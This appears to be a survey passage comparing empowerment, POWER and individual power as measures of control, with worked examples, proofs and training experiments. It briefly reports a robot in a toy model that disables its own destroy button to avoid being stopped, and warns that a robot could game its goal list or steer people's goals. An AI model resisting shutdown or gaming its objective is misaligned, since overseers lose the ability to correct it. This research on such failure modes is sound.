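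Disagreements are also fairly common in random examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 tables with eight actions and five outcomes, drawing each action's outcome probabilities uniformly from all possible distributions. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and the logarithm of N times POWER, a special case of the measure they call individual power, averaged 1.228 bits. They then grouped the tables into worlds of 50 states and ranked the states in each world by capacity and by a quantity that gives the same order as N times POWER. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.581, which means that the rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs. Every outcome in these tables was also a possible goal, which made agreement more likely.

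### An agent that doesn't know its options

All these figures are for an agent that knows what its actions do and always picks the best one. Heitzig and Potham note that their inequality can fail for a person who makes mistakes, because mistakes lower the chance of attaining goals without changing the capacity.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a lottery. A reader could pick the winning ticket, since some policy picks it, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. In their formal example, the agent has an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. The right side has higher POWER under uniform rewards, 0.75 against 0.67, and higher empowerment, 1.58 bits against 1. But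 an agent that learns by trying actions at random on the right will almost certainly find only the fifth outcome.

Their remedy is to average the value of the policies the agent would actually use for each goal, instead of the optimal policies. From a starting point that leads to both sides, POWER is then 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found three of the outcomes, and 5/6 for one that knows all five. Counting only the actions whose effects the agent knows can correct empowerment in a similar way.

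### The rooms and the dial under POWER

In the example of the hall with four rooms and the locked booth with a dial, changing the sensor can reverse the ranking by empowerment. The ranking by POWER can also reverse, depending on whether the dial positions have their own rewards. If every room and every dial position has its own independent uniform reward, the hall scores 4/5 and the booth 8/9. If only the rooms have rewards, the hall still scores 4/5, but the booth counts as a single room and scores 1/2.

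| Differences that count | Empowerment, hall | Empowerment, booth | POWER, hall | POWER, booth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms and all dial positions | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Rooms, and whether the dial is low or high | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Rooms only | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Independent rewards give extra weight to whatever the modeller describes in most detail, though they may look neutral. With 800 dial positions, the booth's POWER is 0.999. Treating each position as a separate state has the same effect here as giving the sensor a fine resolution.

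With a goal prior, we can specify how much the dial matters, which we can't do with a list of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of one part that depends on the room and another that depends on the dial, and that the dial is stuck in one position for an agent in the hall. The booth then has higher POWER than the hall only if the dial's part has a weight of more than about 44%. We could change the empowerment ranking by blurring the dial's reading until its capacity falls below 2 bits, but the model would then describe an agent that sees the dial poorly rather than one that doesn't care much about it.

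### Three objections about time

In an appendix to the later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues raise three objections to empowerment and argue that POWER is a better measure for agents that act over many steps. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the comparison.

The first is that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. This is a disadvantage if the discount rate is known, as it is for a program trained with a fixed γ. For an animal or a person, however, a researcher has to choose γ to calculate POWER, much as they have to choose the horizon n to calculate empowerment. In the example of the agent that waits for a choice of three, the value chosen for γ or n can decide the ranking.

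The second objection is that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a guard starts in a hallway and must alternate between entering either of two rooms and returning to the hallway. After an odd number of steps, the guard can be in either room, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, the guard is always in the hallway, so empowerment is zero, as it would be in a sealed cell. Under uniform rewards, the guard's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.583 as γ approaches 1. Empowerment would stop alternating if the guard could also wait, because the guard could then reach any place in n + 1 steps that it could reach in n. The agents in Klyubin and colleagues' maze could stay put, so the problem doesn't arise there.

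The third objection is that empowerment misses control along the way. Suppose a traveller has lunch in one of two towns and then moves on to one of two other towns for good. A fixed ticket ties each lunch town to a different final town, while an open ticket allows any combination. At every horizon, the traveller has two possible locations with either ticket, so empowerment is 1 bit for both. But a traveller who wants a particular lunch town and a particular final town can always have both with the open ticket, and may have to choose between them with the fixed one. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.617 for the fixed ticket and 0.667 for the open one.

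A bound from Turner's first version shows exactly what empowerment leaves out here. In a world without noise, let Nₜ be the number of states the agent can reach in exactly t steps, so that its t-step empowerment is log₂ Nₜ. For independent uniform rewards, the bound is

POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Nₜ/(Nₜ + 1), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The right-hand side is what the agent would collect if it could be in the best reachable state at every step. The open ticket allows this and reaches the bound of 0.667. The fixed ticket falls short of it because the best lunch town may lead to the worse final town. The empowerment values for all horizons determine the bound, but they don't determine whether the agent can combine its best choices.

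The bound also shows how the discount rate γ affects the comparison between the hall and the booth. If each of the four rooms leads to four more permanent rooms, the hall's POWER is at most 0.80(1 − γ) + 0.94γ, so it can't exceed the booth's 0.89 unless γ is above 0.63. The corresponding change for empowerment was to lengthen the horizon from one step to two.

### Which versions of empowerment meet the objections

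As their own fix, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the whole path instead of only the last outcome. This measure would use the capacity between the agent's actions and the paths produced by stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. They still prefer POWER because it is defined in terms of optimal value.

Their objections apply to the open-loop version of empowerment, which, as Salge and colleagues note, was the only one most researchers had calculated. Process empowerment lets the agent respond to events, but this isn't enough to meet the objections because it still counts only the last outcome. Without noise, it has the same value as the open-loop version. The closed-loop version of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues counts the whole path, so it gives the open ticket 2 bits for its four routes and the fixed ticket 1 bit. It also counts each of the guard's choices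 of room, so the value never falls as the horizon grows. But the value rises by 1 bit every two steps without limit, and the measure still requires a finite horizon.

The definition by Abel and colleagues is more general and leaves even more to choose. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) writes it as the largest directed information from the actions between times a and b to the observations between times c and d. Anyone using it has to choose all four times and the set of agents over which to maximise.

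Under Turner and colleagues' restriction to stationary policies, the guard has to choose the same room on every visit to the hallway. This leaves only two possible paths, so the value is 1 bit at every horizon. In any finite world without noise, the number of such paths never decreases as the horizon grows, and it can't exceed the number of stationary policies. The value therefore eventually stops changing, and using this final value removes the need to pick a horizon.

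One can also replace the horizon with a discount rate. Eysenbach and colleagues did this by measuring the agent's state at a random time. Their value for the guard approaches half a bit as γ approaches 1, but it is the same for both tickets, because one can't tell from a single observation whether the two choices were independent. The supplement to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* mentions another measure, which adds the discounted empowerment of later states to the one-step mutual information. This measure has different values for the two tickets. In the table below, the ticket values use two steps or γ = 1/2.

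| Measure | Guard, as the horizon grows or γ approaches 1 | Fixed ticket | Open ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last outcome (2005 definition) | alternates between 1 and 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whole path, any closed-loop policy | grows without limit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Whole path, stationary policies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| State at a random time | approaches 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
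| Discounted one-step values, times (1 − γ) | approaches 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.75 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | approaches 0.583 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

Counting paths creates another difference from POWER, because an extra path can raise empowerment without raising POWER. Suppose an agent in one room can stay there or go through a one-way door into a second room and stay there. Stationary policies can produce two paths, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the door also opens from the other side, the agent can alternate between the rooms, and this third path raises empowerment to 1.58 bits. The first room's POWER stays the same under every prior over state rewards, because an agent that prefers one room does at least as well by staying in it as by alternating. Turner calls paths like the alternating one dominated and compares them to taking half chocolate and half bananas when one of them is worth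 more to you.

Path-based empowerment therefore counts an option that has no value to an agent whose goals concern only where it is. A guard who has to patrol both rooms does need the door to open both ways, but a reward function that assigns a number to each room can't represent that job. To include it in POWER, the modeller would have to add where the guard has been to the description of each state.

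## Bounds and simulations with an explicit list of goals

One way to include goals like the guard's patrol is to list goals and ask how likely a person would be to attain each one. Heitzig and Potham built such a measure, called individual power, as an objective for AI systems that should preserve people's abilities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, extended the list to goals about paths and proved how individual power relates to empowerment.

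### From a list of goals to a number of bits

In Heitzig and Potham's version, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by getting into any state in the set. Each goal g on the list has an attainment probability C(s, g). This is 1 if the goal already holds in state s, and 0 if the episode has ended without it. In all other cases,

C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

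where γ is a discount rate below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a person has an 80% chance of reaching the goal in exactly two steps and no chance otherwise, C is 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648. The average uses a model of how the person would act when pursuing g, including habits and mistakes, whereas POWER assumes the best possible policy.

Individual power combines these probabilities into one number:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals on the list

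A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits, which equals the empowerment of an agent with k reachable outcomes. The exponent ζ determines how much unreliable options count.

The list has to meet one condition, called coverage, which is that every state must belong to at least one goal. The current state then always contributes a 1 to the sum, so individual power can't be negative. Coverage is a weak condition, since even a list with a single goal that contains every state satisfies it, and everybody's individual power is then zero.

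### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. Those about attainment leave two functions in the recursion open, and the authors choose the simplest ones, which they call a pragmatic choice. The axioms about combining goals settle more:

1. The measure must ignore the goals' names and rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable. Goals that are equally attainable in two states must not affect how those states compare, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. These conditions force a sum of some function f(C) over the goals, inside another increasing function.
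2. Shifting attainment probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. This "reliability preference" makes f curve upwards.
3. Discounting all goals equally must not change any ranking. This leaves only powers, f(C) = C^ζ (up to a constant factor), with ζ above 1.
4. If two situations don't interact and each goal is a pair of goals, one from each situation, the two powers must add up. This requires the logarithm.

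The second axiom is the most debatable. Suppose one machine has two buttons, each of which always delivers a different prize. A second machine also has two buttons, but each picks between two prizes by a fair coin toss, with four different prizes in all. Empowerment is 1 bit for both machines. With ζ = 2, individual power is 1 bit for the first and log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits for the second. Many people would agree that the first machine gives more control. But the axiom also ranks a person with a 90% chance at one goal and a 10% chance at another above someone with a 50% chance at each, even though anyone who wants the second goal would be better off with the 50% chance.

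Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. If chance alone picks one of k equally likely outcomes, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the negative of the value for a person who picks the outcome. But the argument requires a list of goals that leaves out the current state, because coverage rules out negative values.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 predecessor, has the same formula but reaches it largely through design choices. It calls the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" and uses an exponent above 1 to give a robot a reason to reduce people's uncertainty.

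### Menus, mistakes and labels

Heitzig and Potham prefer individual power to empowerment partly because it can account for human error. Suppose an assistant decides how many options to offer, and the person's odds of picking the option they want are e^β to 1 against each of the others. With k options, individual power is highest near

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

If β and ζ are both 2, individual power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. Empowerment keeps rising, from 1 bit to 2.58 and then 4.32, so an assistant that maximises it offers as many options as it can. The best menu size also depends on the reliability preference, ζ. With ζ = 1, longer menus always give more individual power, however often the person picks the wrong item.

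A robot can also benefit from asking for confirmation when people make mistakes. Suppose a person who wants one of two tasks done gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, each goal's attainment probability is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once and starts over when the answers differ, the probability is 0.964. Asking for confirmation twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the added delay. Under the forerunner, which doesn't discount the first round, the robot asks for confirmation twice.

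In a third case, a robot offers two buttons, one for each task, but doesn't reveal which is which. The person has to guess, so they attain each goal with probability 1/2, and with ζ = 2 their individual power is −1 bit. It would be 0 bits if the robot simply did one of the tasks, and 1 bit if it labelled the buttons and the person made no mistakes. The robot therefore has a reason to commit to what each button does. Heitzig and Potham expect a similar effect for social norms, since people attain more when others behave predictably.

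Empowerment can reflect some of this if the modeller includes the mistakes and the ignorance in the channel. If wrong answers count as noise and the delay is ignored, the two-task channel has a capacity of 0.531 bits without confirmation and 0.905 bits with one confirmation. Context-free empowerment is zero for the unlabelled buttons, as it was for the staircase lamp with an unknown second switch. Heitzig and Potham compare against the standard version, which assumes that the person knows the channel and uses it without error.

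Some consequences of maximising individual power are less welcome. In another of their small models, a robot that helps a person can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button enabled but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently stop it from helping.

### Goal revelation

To connect individual power with empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce a quantity between the two. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal G that a person pursues and the trajectory ξ, the sequence of states that results:

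Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s)

Revelation is the average number of bits an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. Calculating it requires a prior over goals, which is uniform over the list unless stated otherwise. With N equally likely goals, revelation is at most log₂ N bits, and it is zero if the person acts the same way whatever the goal.

Revelation can fall short of this maximum because different goals may lead to the same behaviour, which the paper calls aliasing, or because different behaviours may produce the same trajectories, which it calls ambiguity. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal.

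### The chain of bounds

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B(s) ≤ Rev(s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

B(s) is a lower bound calculated from individual power. I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the trajectory, and E(s) is closed-loop empowerment, measured over the whole trajectory. All four quantities cover the same fixed number of steps.

**The floor.** An observer watches the trajectory and guesses whichever goal it satisfies. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so its average accuracy is at least c = 2^I(s)/N. Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s, limits the uncertainty that can remain when someone guesses with an error rate of e. To remove it, the observer would need to learn whether the guess was right, which takes h(e) bits on average, and in a share e of cases also which of the other N − 1 goals was the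 true one. With e = 1 − c, this gives

B(s) = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1)

or zero if c is no better than a random guess. If a person attains each of four goals 90% of the time, with ζ = 1 and no discounting, the floor is 1.37 bits. With ζ = 2 it is only 1.00, because squaring the probabilities understates how often the person succeeds.

This link requires the most assumptions. The goals must be equally likely, and no trajectory may satisfy two of them, because the observer couldn't then tell which one the person wanted. Before anyone acts, no goal may already be certain to succeed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep goals from overlapping by counting only the first target a person reaches, so passing through another target on the way counts as failure.

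For two goals with a 90% success rate, the floor is 0.531 bits. The lamp switch that does the opposite when it fails reveals exactly that much, and the one that flashes red reveals 0.9 bits. The floor is the same for both because it depends only on how often the person succeeds.

**Revelation and directed information.** The second link assumes that the goal influences the world only through the person's actions. A robot that had read the person's diary could act on the goal directly, and the trajectory would then reveal the goal even if the person had never acted on it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the robot's behaviour to depend only on the current state. Directed information exceeds revelation by the influence that comes from randomness in the person's behaviour, such as experimenting. The two are equal when the person follows a fixed plan for each goal.

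**Directed information and empowerment.** The last link needs no assumption about goals. Empowerment is a maximum over policies, and the person's behaviour, averaged over goals, is one of those policies, so it can't convey more information than the maximum. But the link can fail under the 2005 definition. If the traveller with the open ticket has one possible goal for each pair of towns, the trajectory reveals 2 bits, while empowerment measured at the final town is 1 bit.

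Raising individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for revelation and for empowerment. The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction.

### Nine bits and no attainable goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues first show this with a person who stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and has three steps. Each of the four goals is to be in a different room. There is also a board of seven on-off switches, which none of the goals involves. The robot can make either the doors or the switches respond, but not both.

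If the switches respond, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. But a person who wants to enter a room tries its door, which does nothing, so every goal produces the same trajectory and none is attainable. If the doors respond instead, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub. That gives only 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits, but the person is now certain to achieve any of the goals.

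| What responds | Empowerment, whole path | Empowerment, last state | Revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches. The 2005 definition ranks the two choices in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on counting whole paths. In three steps the person can leave the board in 64 different patterns if the switches respond, but can end up in only five places if the doors do. With m switches, N rooms and T steps, empowerment is T log₂ (m + 1) for the switches and log₂ (NT + 1) for the doors, so the gap between them can grow without limit.

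A resourceful person might use the board to signal which room they want. This could raise revelation to 2 bits, but the doors would stay shut.

### The swapped buttons

High revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose there are two goals, each with a button that works 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same visible failure. If somebody swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the button that used to be right, the outcomes reveal the person's goal as well as before, but the person never reaches it.

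An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, because each goal still has a distinctive result. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the chance of attaining each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the same for any relabelling that moves every goal to a different result, provided that, before the change, pursuing one goal never attains another by accident. So no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee any success.

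Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, since a channel's capacity doesn't depend on the names of its outcomes. POWER wouldn't change either, because it assumes the best policy, which after the swap is to press the other button. Individual power changes only because the modeled person doesn't adapt. If the person notices the swap and changes buttons, the success rate is 90% again. The example therefore shows the danger of interfaces that people misunderstand, and any measure that detects this danger must model what people believe about the interface.

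### A floor from usage records

The probabilities in individual power concern goals that a person may not have, so nobody can read them off a record of actual behaviour. For a deployed system, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a second floor, which also allows goals to overlap. It needs the share p of episodes in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and the share q of the listed goals that an average episode satisfies, intended or not:

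Rev(s) ≥ p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose the list has ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and an average episode satisfies two of the ten. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.2, and the floor is 1.2 bits. If people do no better than chance, so that p equals q, the floor is zero.

The floor also rises when people do worse than chance. A system that always prevents the intended goal but satisfies five of the other nine has a floor of 1 bit, so anyone monitoring the system has to check that p is above q. They also need to know which goal people were pursuing in each episode. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring only, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

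### Random environments

The switches and the swapped buttons are deliberately extreme, so the same paper also compares the measures in the 1,000 random environments mentioned earlier, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. The person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and revelation 0.497 bits, so about 85% of the capacity was used to reveal goals. The floor averaged 0.274 bits. Most of the initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal remained. Of this, 1.687 bits remained because outcomes were noisy and 0.138 bits because two or more goals called for the same action.

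Within an environment, the rank correlation between empowerment and revelation averaged 0.751, which means the two measures ordered about 88% of pairs of states the same way. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state out of 50 in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so chance agreement is far lower than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these figures. Most of the disagreements between empowerment and revelation were also small. The state with the highest revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

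This set-up favours agreement, as the paper acknowledges. All five outcomes are goals, so no influence is useless, unlike with the board of switches. The person also knows what every action does, unlike with the swapped buttons. Agreement can disappear entirely if some influence is useless or the person doesn't know what every action does. Even without these problems, agreement weakens as the environments grow. The correlation between empowerment and revelation is 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation covers only single steps, so it can't show whether agreement is better or worse when a person makes several choices in a row.

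### What the list decides

The board of switches is a serious problem for using empowerment as an assistant's objective. Real environments contain many things that a person could change but has no reason to, and empowerment counts every one that the outcome variable registers. But individual power gives the switches no value only because the list of goals leaves them out. Suppose the list also included every pattern that the person could make on the board in three steps, apart from the starting one. Making the switches respond would then put 63 goals within reach, for an individual power of 5.98 bits without discounting. The doors would still give 2 bits, so individual power, like empowerment, would favour the switches.

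The formula for individual power weights every entry on the list of goals equally, since it is the logarithm of an equally weighted average over the list, plus log₂ N. Leaving a goal out gives it a weight of zero, and splitting it into several entries gives it more weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that individual power carries no prior, which is true in the sense that the robot holds no belief about which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham themselves suggest that a system could replace the equal weights with a prior that it learns.

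Splitting a goal is also a way to game the measure. If the two goals on the list are tea and coffee, and a drinks machine serves both, its user has 1 bit of individual power. If somebody replaces the entry for tea with seven entries that differ only in the cup, and the machine has all seven cups, the user has 3 bits but still only two drinks to choose from. A robot that helped to write the list could raise its score this way without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goals, and Heitzig and Potham worry about "convenient" goal sets that lead to wishful thinking.

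Adding unattainable goals to the list doesn't change individual power, as one of the axioms requires, but it weakens the lower bound. With four goals, each of which the agent can achieve with certainty, the lower bound is 2 bits. Adding four unattainable goals reduces it to 0.60 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal so that nobody has to write a list of goals. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Empowerment had the same problem in the example of the booth and its dial. The 2025 forerunner had rejected single states as goals for a related reason: such a list would not behave well when someone refines the model.

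An explicit list has one practical advantage, which is that people who live with an assistant can read the list, see that it covers rooms but not switches, and object. The same omission is harder to notice when it results from a sensor's resolution.

Neither measure accounts for an assistant's influence on people's goals. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is very hard to separate good ways of changing them, such as giving advice, from bad ones. Individual power covers every goal on the list, whichever one the person holds, so an assistant that talks somebody out of one listed goal and into another leaves it unchanged, as long as both goals remain as attainable as before. Empowerment doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on the person's goal.

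## Training experiments: agents rewarded for their own empowerment

An agent whose only reward is its own empowerment needs no list of goals. Experiments with such agents show what pursuing empowerment leads to over thousands or even billions of steps. Someone still has to pick a task and test the agent on it to judge whether it did well.

An agent can be rewarded for reaching states where its potential empowerment is high, or for raising its effective empowerment by making its actions more informative. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls effective empowerment "on-policy empowerment".

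### Balancing without a reward

Jung and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward usually used in three balancing problems with empowerment. In one problem, a motor was too weak to lift a pendulum in a single swing. With a horizon of three steps, the controller swung the pendulum up and held it there, following a path close to the optimal controller's. In another, the controller kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. The bicycle falls when it leans more than 12 degrees, and empowerment is then zero because no action has any effect.

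The hardest problem was the acrobot, two jointed rods that swing from a high bar like a gymnast, with a motor only at the hips. The controller swung it up into a handstand and held it there. But Jung and colleagues had added a "balance" action, a feedback rule they had worked out for the handstand. The rule is useful only near the handstand, so it doesn't explain the swing up, but it means the set of actions already contained information about the target.

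Jung and colleagues also chose the horizon, the noise and the length of a step separately for each problem, by trial and error, and used the shortest horizon that had the desired effect. If a researcher adjusts the settings until a handstand appears, the handstand is partly a result of that tuning.

Tiomkin and colleagues later balanced a similar pair of rods without a balance action. In a 30-second run, their controller brought both rods upright using only weak torques at the middle joint. They explain that when control is weak, empowerment depends on how strongly small pushes affect the future, and a pendulum is most sensitive at the top, where a slight push decides which way it falls. Two related measures of sensitivity also brought a single pendulum upright, in about 10 seconds compared with 13 for empowerment, so this behavior isn't unique to the 2005 definition.

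Jung and colleagues point out that their controller would fail if the target were an oblique angle, even one the motor could hold. They consider such a target unnatural and describe their tasks as survival problems, in which the agent must avoid states where nothing it does matters. Success at these tasks shows that the states that count as good in them are highly empowered, but it doesn't show that empowerment is neutral between goals. For example, the same controller would hinder someone who wanted the pendulum to hang still, perhaps to repair it.

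Details of a simulation can also make a good state look more empowered. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid and found that it rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is in the car, near the destination. The taxi should go to both places, but part of the rise at the destination comes from a rule that ends the episode after each delivery and puts the taxi back in the centre, which gives it another place it can reach.

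In a last test, the controller had to learn how the pendulum moves. It treated actions with uncertain results as highly empowering, which made it try them. It reached its final performance in 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard algorithm that received a reward for the upright position, needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the state space. However, RMAX achieved a better final score (about 78 against 56). Empowerment explains only part of the difference in speed. RMAX also had to discover where the reward was, and it learned about each grid cell separately, whereas the empowerment controller used a statistical model that generalises between nearby states.

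### A bound that a network can learn

Calculating empowerment directly becomes too expensive when the agent sees images or when many objects can move. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the calculation with a lower bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived. It starts from the symmetry of mutual information:

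I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The last term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains for someone who sees the outcome. It equals the average of −log₂ p(a | s, s′), where p is the true probability of the actions given the outcome. Nobody knows p in a large world, so a neural network called a decoder supplies an estimate q. Using q instead of p can only raise the average, because the difference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Therefore

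I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

For the lamp switch that does the opposite one time in ten, the true value is 0.531 bits if the agent uses both positions equally. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the position matching the lamp gives exactly this figure. At 70%, the bound drops to 0.363 bits, and at 99% it is only 0.323, because confident errors lower it sharply. The agent needs to sample outcomes, but it can do so without knowing their probabilities.

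The training loop alternates between the two parts of the bound:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the starting state, the action sequence and the final state.
2. The decoder learns from these records to assign a higher probability to the actions that the agent actually took.
3. A second network, the source, learns to favour action sequences that the decoder can recover from their outcomes. A limit on the entropy of the source keeps the solution from diverging.
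4. The same training produces an estimate of empowerment for each state, which the agent uses to choose its next action.

Alternating steps 2 and 3 with exact tables instead of networks gives the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. With networks, the computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in rooms with at most 400 positions, where they could compute empowerment exactly. The networks received only images of 20 by 20 pixels, and the horizon was five steps. In a world with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90, which suggests that the errors were mostly in the scale of the values rather than their order. The estimates also peaked in the same places as the exact values, such as the centre of a large room.

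The next experiments used worlds that change. Empowerment was highest around a key until the agent had it, and then highest near the door that the key opens. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent walled itself off with bricks. In a physics simulation, it learned to flee a predator. As in the balancing problems, failure deprives the agent of control, here because lava and capture reset it.

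Mohamed and Rezende argue that working from pixels removes the need to design a state representation, since the agent takes account of every object in view. But the image is then the outcome variable, so empowerment depends on what the agent can change in the picture. An agent could gain a lot of empowerment from controlling a large screen, but little from a small switch that starts a machine out of view.

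### Mixing empowerment with an ordinary reward

Most people who train an agent do have a task in mind, and they might use empowerment only to help the agent learn it. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, gave the agent this reward at every step:

α R(s, a) + β log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)]

R is the ordinary reward, and π is the agent's policy. The logarithm measures how much more probable the action becomes once its outcome is known, and its average is the mutual information between actions and outcomes under π. The weights α and β set the relative importance of the reward and the logarithm. In a variant, the agent first learns a separate policy for empowerment, and the resulting empowerment values are added to the ordinary reward as a bonus.

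Leibfried and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. Both learned faster at the start on three pendulum tasks. The combined method also learned faster at the start on a four-legged robot, and the bonus helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. But neither version was consistently better than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues point out that the two rewards can conflict when a task rewards visiting states with low empowerment, as in their grid example, where the goal is in the lower left and the most empowered states are in the upper right.

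*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested whether empowerment helps an agent find a reward that comes only at the end of a task. Two networks predicted the next observation, but only one received the agent's action as input. The agent earned a bonus for how much better that network's predictions were than the other's. Another agent earned a bonus for novelty, and a third had no bonus. The table gives the average number of frames each agent took to succeed over ten runs, counting failed runs as 10 million frames.

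| Task | No bonus | Novelty | Empowerment-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key, open a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Fetch a ball behind a locked door | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The empowerment-like bonus clearly helped with the three rooms, though novelty helped more. The differences on the middle task weren't statistically significant, and on the last task the empowerment-like bonus was the best of the three by a small margin. The bonus is only loosely tied to empowerment, through three assumptions about the networks.

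### From action sequences to skills

The 2015 method still plans with open-loop sequences, which underestimate control when the agent could react to events. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced sequences with skills, which they call options. The agent receives a code z, follows the policy that belongs to this code, and stops in some final state. A decoder then tries to recover the code from the starting and final states, and the agent earns

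log q(z | s, s′) − log p(z | s)

The reward is high when the code is easy to infer from the final state but was hard to guess beforehand. An agent following a skill can react to what happens along the way, so the average reward is a lower bound on a closed-loop form of empowerment. Gregor and colleagues note that this counts only the options an agent knows how to use, not everything that is possible in theory.

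Training on this reward is unstable. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, explains that the reward is noisy until the networks have converged. A decoder also performs poorly in unfamiliar states, which lowers the reward for visiting them. Gregor and colleagues proposed a second version without explicit codes, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that its reward is biased in environments with chance events and can lead to less than maximal empowerment.

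Variational Intrinsic Control learns the distribution over codes along with the skills. *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN, 2018) keeps that distribution fixed and rewards the agent when the states it visits reveal the code. DADS (Archit Sharma and colleagues, 2020) also keeps the distribution fixed, but bases the reward on how much the code helps predict the next state from the current one.

| Method | What should reveal the skill | Distribution over skills | Decoder or model |
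|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Intrinsic Control | Final state, given the start | learned | learned |
| DIAYN | States visited | fixed | learned |
| DADS | Next state, given the current one | fixed | learned |

Capacity is defined with a free input distribution, so fixing the distribution over skills seems to depart from empowerment. But DIAYN reports that when the distribution was learned, the effective number of skills fell sharply on two control tasks. A skill that the decoder already recognises gains probability and so gets more practice, while the others get less. Some shrinkage would be correct even with perfect training, because the capacity-achieving distribution uses at most as many skills as there are states. But a skill can also disappear because it was slow to develop.

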